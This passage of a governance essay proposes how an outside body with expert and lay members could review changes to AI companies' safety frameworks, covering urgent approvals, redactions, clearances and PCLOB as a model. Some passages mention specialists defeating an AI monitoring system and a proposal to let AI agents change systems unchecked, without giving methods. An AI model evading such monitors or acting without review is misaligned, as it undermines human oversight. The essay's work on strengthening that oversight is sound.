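| 52 | Decision | Members vote and publish their reasons |
| 60 | Company reply | The company accepts the decision, revises its draft or appeals |

The notice should explain in plain words what the company could do afterwards that it cannot do now. In this case, the company could let AI agents change its systems without anyone checking the changes first.

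Three weeks is short for a comment period, as American agencies often allow 30 to 60 days for a new regulation. But specialists found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system in three weeks, and ordinary readers can find problems too. Readers spotted an ambiguous AI research threshold in Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, and a comment period would have let them point it out before the rule took effect. Instead, Anthropic clarified the wording 37 days later.

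Staff should group the comments by argument instead of counting them, because a company or a campaign can easily produce thousands of identical ones. The briefing should then answer each distinct argument.

At the public part of the hearing, an executive would explain the change, a critic would reply, and members would question both. In a closed session, the specialists would describe how they had tried to get past the monitor. Suppose they succeeded more often than members had agreed to accept before the test. Three of the five experts still support the change, but four of the six lay members vote against it, and approval requires a majority of each group. The body sends the change back and suggests dropping the approval rule only for low-risk systems and only for six months. If the company adopts that suggestion, the second review needs to cover only what is new.

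### Sixty days and the pace of revision

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026, at intervals of 37, 27, 27 and 43 days, all shorter than a 60-day review. If Anthropic had submitted each version for a full review on its issue date, the body would often have been working on two drafts at once, and on three for about a week.

The body could keep up if its staff cleared small changes within the first week. Suppose only the February rewrite and the July change to the AI research threshold, which came 134 days apart, had gone to a full review. Even if the rewrite had needed 120 days instead of 60, the body would have finished it two weeks before the July draft arrived. A 60-day wait would also give a company a reason to combine its amendments, which would make them easier to follow.

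### Urgent changes

Changes that only tighten a framework would take effect immediately, so the body would need an urgent procedure only for changes that loosen one. For example, during an outbreak, classifiers that block questions about dangerous pathogens might also block hospital researchers who need answers that week. The company could apply to three members on call, including at least one lay member, and they would have to reply within two days.

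The three members' approval would cover only those researchers and would expire after 30 days. The full body would begin an ordinary review at once, and only it could extend the exception. The three members should not be able to approve a step the company could not reverse, such as publishing a model's weights, because a later review could not undo it.

Exceptions like this can become routine. American agencies may skip advance notice of a rule if they have "good cause" or if Congress tells them to. The Government Accountability Office found that they skipped it for about 35% of major rules between 2003 and 2010.

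An AI body could limit the urgent route to emergencies that arise outside the industry, so neither a planned launch nor a competitor's new model would qualify. The body should publish every application. After two applications in a year, any further ones would go to all the members. A company that had exaggerated an emergency would lose access to the route for a year.

Anthropic has promised that if it starts using certain models internally between risk reports, it will discuss in the next report whether that decision still looks reasonable given what it has since learned. An outside body should review every urgent approval in the same way, including whether its own three members were right to grant it.

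### Rules for each kind of secret

Anthropic names four reasons for removing material from a public risk report: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It can also remove material for other reasons. A reviewing body should have a closed list of reasons, with a separate rule for each kind of material.

| Material | Example | Who in the body sees it | What the public learns |
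|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous technical detail | A way past a safeguard against biological weapons | Two specialists, who tell members how serious it is | That there was a weakness, once the company has fixed it |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, or the cost of a model | All members, under a confidentiality agreement | A general description |
| Personal data | Names in interviews and incident records | Staff, who remove names unless they matter | Nothing that identifies anyone |
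| Legally privileged advice | A lawyer's opinion on a change | Nobody, unless the company agrees | That the company withheld advice |
| Classified information | Intelligence about a plan to steal a model | Members with security clearance | A summary that the government has cleared |
| Inside information | A likely delay to a major release | All members, who may not trade on it | The news, at the same time as investors |

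The rule for dangerous detail applies to expert members as well as lay ones. An economist and a bus driver both need to know that a method works and how much skill it takes, but not how to carry it out.

Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice secret, even from a court. If it shows the advice to outsiders, it may lose that protection, so it can have a fair reason not to share it. But a company might also send an awkward safety analysis through its lawyers to hide it. The privilege should therefore cover only the legal advice, not the test results or other facts the lawyers discussed. A company that withholds its lawyers' advice should also be unable to cite it in support of a change.

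#### Security clearance

Lay members would find it harder than many experts to get access to classified information. Someone who has advised the US government on weapons may already have a clearance, whereas a person chosen by lottery almost certainly does not. The government generally clears only citizens, after a background investigation that can take months and covers debts, drug use and relatives abroad. These requirements would exclude some groups more than others and partly undo the balance the lottery was designed to achieve. An administration could also keep a critic from seeing the evidence by refusing or delaying a clearance.

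Few framework changes are likely to depend on classified information, because most of the evidence belongs to the company. To prepare for those that do, at least two lay members could apply for clearance as soon as they are chosen. Once cleared, they could check that the summary of the classified information given to their colleagues was fair.

If no lay member had clearance, a cleared outside lawyer could argue the public's side. The secret court that oversees American foreign surveillance sometimes appoints a lawyer, called an amicus, for a similar purpose. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes how one amicus warned the court that checks on people entering the country could reveal Americans' identities. Limits on those checks followed. The post raises the concern that they may go too far, but the example shows that one well-informed outsider can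 influence a secret process.

#### Share trading

Members would often know things that could move a developer's share price, such as whether a safety problem might delay its next model. Anthropic released two models on November 9, 2026 and began presenting its shares to investors the next day, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. Anyone reviewing its framework that week could have held information that investors wanted. Trading on such information, or passing it to someone who trades, can be a crime.

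The law applies equally to experts, but former regulators and company directors have usually dealt with it before. A lay member might not realise that telling a brother "their next model is late" could get them both into legal trouble.

News of a delay could affect chip makers and cloud companies as well as developers, so a ban on owning developers' shares would not be enough. Members should not trade individual shares in any of these companies during their term or for six months afterwards. The body's lawyers should give free advice to members and their spouses. The body should publish its notices and decisions when the stock market is closed, so that no investor learns of them first.

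### The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US body created in 2007, already has access to far more sensitive secrets. It examines whether counterterrorism programmes respect privacy and civil liberties. The president nominates people to its five seats, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three members may belong to one party.

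Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* recommends PCLOB as a model for overseeing security agencies' use of AI. The board can read classified documents, question officials, and take a refusal to the head of the agency. It can also obtain a subpoena through the attorney general for information held outside the government. The board had not complained in its reports of any trouble getting information, a much better record than Meta's Oversight Board has.

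PCLOB has had few people to use this access. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and a budget of $12.3 million. Since its creation it had published eight reports on counterterrorism programmes and four follow-up assessments, fewer than one publication a year. The chair is the only board member who works full-time, and the others may work only a limited number of days a year. An AI body that had to decide within 60 days could not operate this way, and it would need several technologists.

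Each PCLOB member has a lawyer as a personal adviser, according to PCLOB's *Board Staff*. PCLOB's members are not lay people, since the law requires expertise in civil liberties and privacy, but the arrangement would suit lay members well. They could test an argument with their adviser in private before making it in front of the experts.

#### Vacancies and dismissals

Vacancies have often stopped the board from working. By the time of Just Security's analysis, only one member had ever served a full six-year term, and most had served about three years. In early 2025 President Trump removed the three Democrats, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican. The board needs three members for a quorum. Without a quorum, it cannot open or close projects, though staff can continue work it has already approved, according to The Record's *Trump admin tells all Democrats on intelligence oversight board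 to resign*.

In April 2026, with Williams still the only member, the staff published a report on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant. They concluded that the programme was valuable and that the agencies were following its rules better. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report as the work of a single member who favoured the programme, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). A PCLOB spokesperson replied that the staff were following rules the board had adopted in October 2024, when it still had a quorum.

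The staff's conclusions may well be right. The Volokh Conspiracy welcomed the report and noted that FBI searches for Americans' information had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to about 7,400 in 2025. But Nextgov gives the 2024 figure as 5,518, so searches rose by about a third in the latest year. Members could reasonably have disagreed about which comparison mattered more, but the board had no second member to write a dissent. A rule meant for gaps in membership had become the board's way of issuing a major report, and an urgent route could grow beyond its purpose in the same way.

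Two of the dismissed members sued. In 2025 a district court found their removal unlawful and ordered their reinstatement (Midpage, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025), but the government appealed. The appeals court put the case on hold while the Supreme Court considered whether the president could freely dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the commissioners' protection from dismissal and overruled the 1935 precedent that had supported such protections (National Law Review, *End of the Line*, 2026).

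The appeals court heard the PCLOB case on November 17. The members' lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved PCLOB out of the Executive Office of the President and deleted a clause from its statute, according to *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

If the president can dismiss PCLOB's members at will even though PCLOB can only give advice, a federal AI body that could block a company would have little chance of protecting its own members from dismissal. That strengthens the case for a state body or one based on contracts with developers.

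### Disputed redactions and published reasons

Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose every redaction in a public risk report, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. Its outside reviewers can publicly disagree with a redaction, but the policy gives them no power to reverse it.

An independent arbitrator, such as a retired judge advised by a security specialist, could settle disputes over what to redact within five working days. Neither the company nor the reviewing body should make the final decision, because the company benefits from secrecy and members who have fought for access may underestimate how much a harmless-looking detail would help an attacker. The company would have to identify the harm that publication would cause and show that removing less text would not prevent it. Until the arbitrator decided, members could read the disputed passage unless one of the stricter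 rules applied, but it would stay out of the public version.

Redactions to protect trade secrets could lapse after two years unless the company showed that publication would still do harm. An arbitrator could not declassify government information, so the body should have a duty to ask for its release. Just Security recommends such a duty for an AI overseer because critics, including a member of PCLOB, objected that the board had not tried to declassify its report on the XKeyscore surveillance programme.

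The body should write its full reasons first and then remove the secrets, because if it writes for publication from the start, it can hide weak reasoning behind vague language. In the monitoring example, the full reasons would describe the attacks that worked. The body would leave the methods out of the public version, but could still report that specialists had defeated the monitor more often than the members' limit allowed. It should also say whether members would have reached the same decision without the secret evidence. The arbitrator could read both versions and confirm that the public one was not misleading.

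This does not completely solve the problem. The Volokh Conspiracy found one section of the 2026 PCLOB report "somewhat opaque" because of the rules on classified information. Readers could learn that the staff doubted whether agencies were fully carrying out Congress's intent for border checks, but could not properly judge whether the doubt was justified.

### Checks on the reviewing body

Written reasons make it harder for members to decide on grounds they would be embarrassed to defend, and they help companies predict the next decision. Dissents show how close a decision was and stop a majority from presenting a disputed judgement as unanimous. Dissents should follow the same secrecy rules as the main decision, but the chair should not be able to edit them. A company may quote a dissent to make a decision look weak, but that is a reasonable risk to take so that the public can see the disagreement.

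Members should declare conflicts of interest when they are appointed and again before every review. A member whose sister sells monitoring software has no conflict in most reviews but a serious one in the example above.

The company should be able to correct the facts in a draft decision, so that the body does not reject a change because of a simple mistake. The company should see only the factual part, two days before publication. If it also saw the result, it would have time to lobby members, and its employees might be tempted to trade on it.

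Protection from retaliation has to cover more than the company's own staff. American law forbids employers to dismiss people for serving on a federal jury, and lay members need similar protection in their ordinary jobs. Outside researchers should not lose access to the company's models for criticising a draft. Employees may also want advice before they complain. In March 2026 Anthropic published a policy that lets staff ask informally about possible breaches of its framework, and a reviewing body could offer the same service to people unsure whether they have anything to report.

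An appeal should correct a decision if the body broke its procedure, exceeded its powers or had no evidence for a key finding. The judge should not replace the members' view of acceptable risk with a different one, since that would make the lay seats pointless. If the appeal succeeded, the judge would send the case back, and the old safeguard would remain in force until the body decided again.

Most discussions of appeal focus on appeals by the company. If only companies could appeal, members would soon learn that only a refusal could lead to months of litigation, which would bias them towards approval. Any three members, or a public-interest group that commented on the draft, should therefore be able to appeal against an approval on the same grounds as a company appealing against a refusal.

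### Challenges from outside

Members can review only what they are told about. If a company quietly reinterprets a rule, or decides that a change is too small to submit, a customer or researcher may be the first to notice. The public therefore needs a way to request a review.

The threshold for requesting a review should keep the number of requests manageable without being too hard to meet. Meta's Oversight Board receives more than half a million appeals a year and can decide very few of them. Facebook's old requirement that 30% of users vote made their veto almost impossible to use. An AI oversight body could accept a request backed by 5,000 people or five independent organisations, and have 30 days to open a review or explain in writing why it would not. It could reject repeat requests that contain no new evidence.

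In *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, Cohen and Suzor give a broader reason for such rights. They argue that the power to challenge a decision from outside is as necessary as taking part in making it. Companies often consult people about narrow questions and leave out questions that threaten their commercial aims. Even a well-run discussion can exclude people, because participants may not know how a decision would affect those who are absent. A consensus can then hide disagreement. The possibility of a challenge gives those in power a continuing reason to pay attention to people who have no part in the decision.

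They identify three conditions for this. People must be able to organise, different institutions must hold different powers, and outsiders need information that does not come only from the company. For framework changes, this could mean paying small groups for the time they spend on comments, keeping the appeal judge separate from the reviewing body, and publishing outside specialists' findings as well as the company's.

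The readers who questioned Anthropic's version 3.0 support the argument, since they had neither a seat nor access to secrets.

But outside challenge has its own biases. Trade associations are better organised than most of the public and could flood the body with requests to loosen safeguards. Few people will organise against a danger that may never arrive and that nobody could trace in advance to a particular amendment. Outsiders also cannot contest evidence they have not seen, so if a change depended on a secret test result, only someone inside the process could ask what it was.
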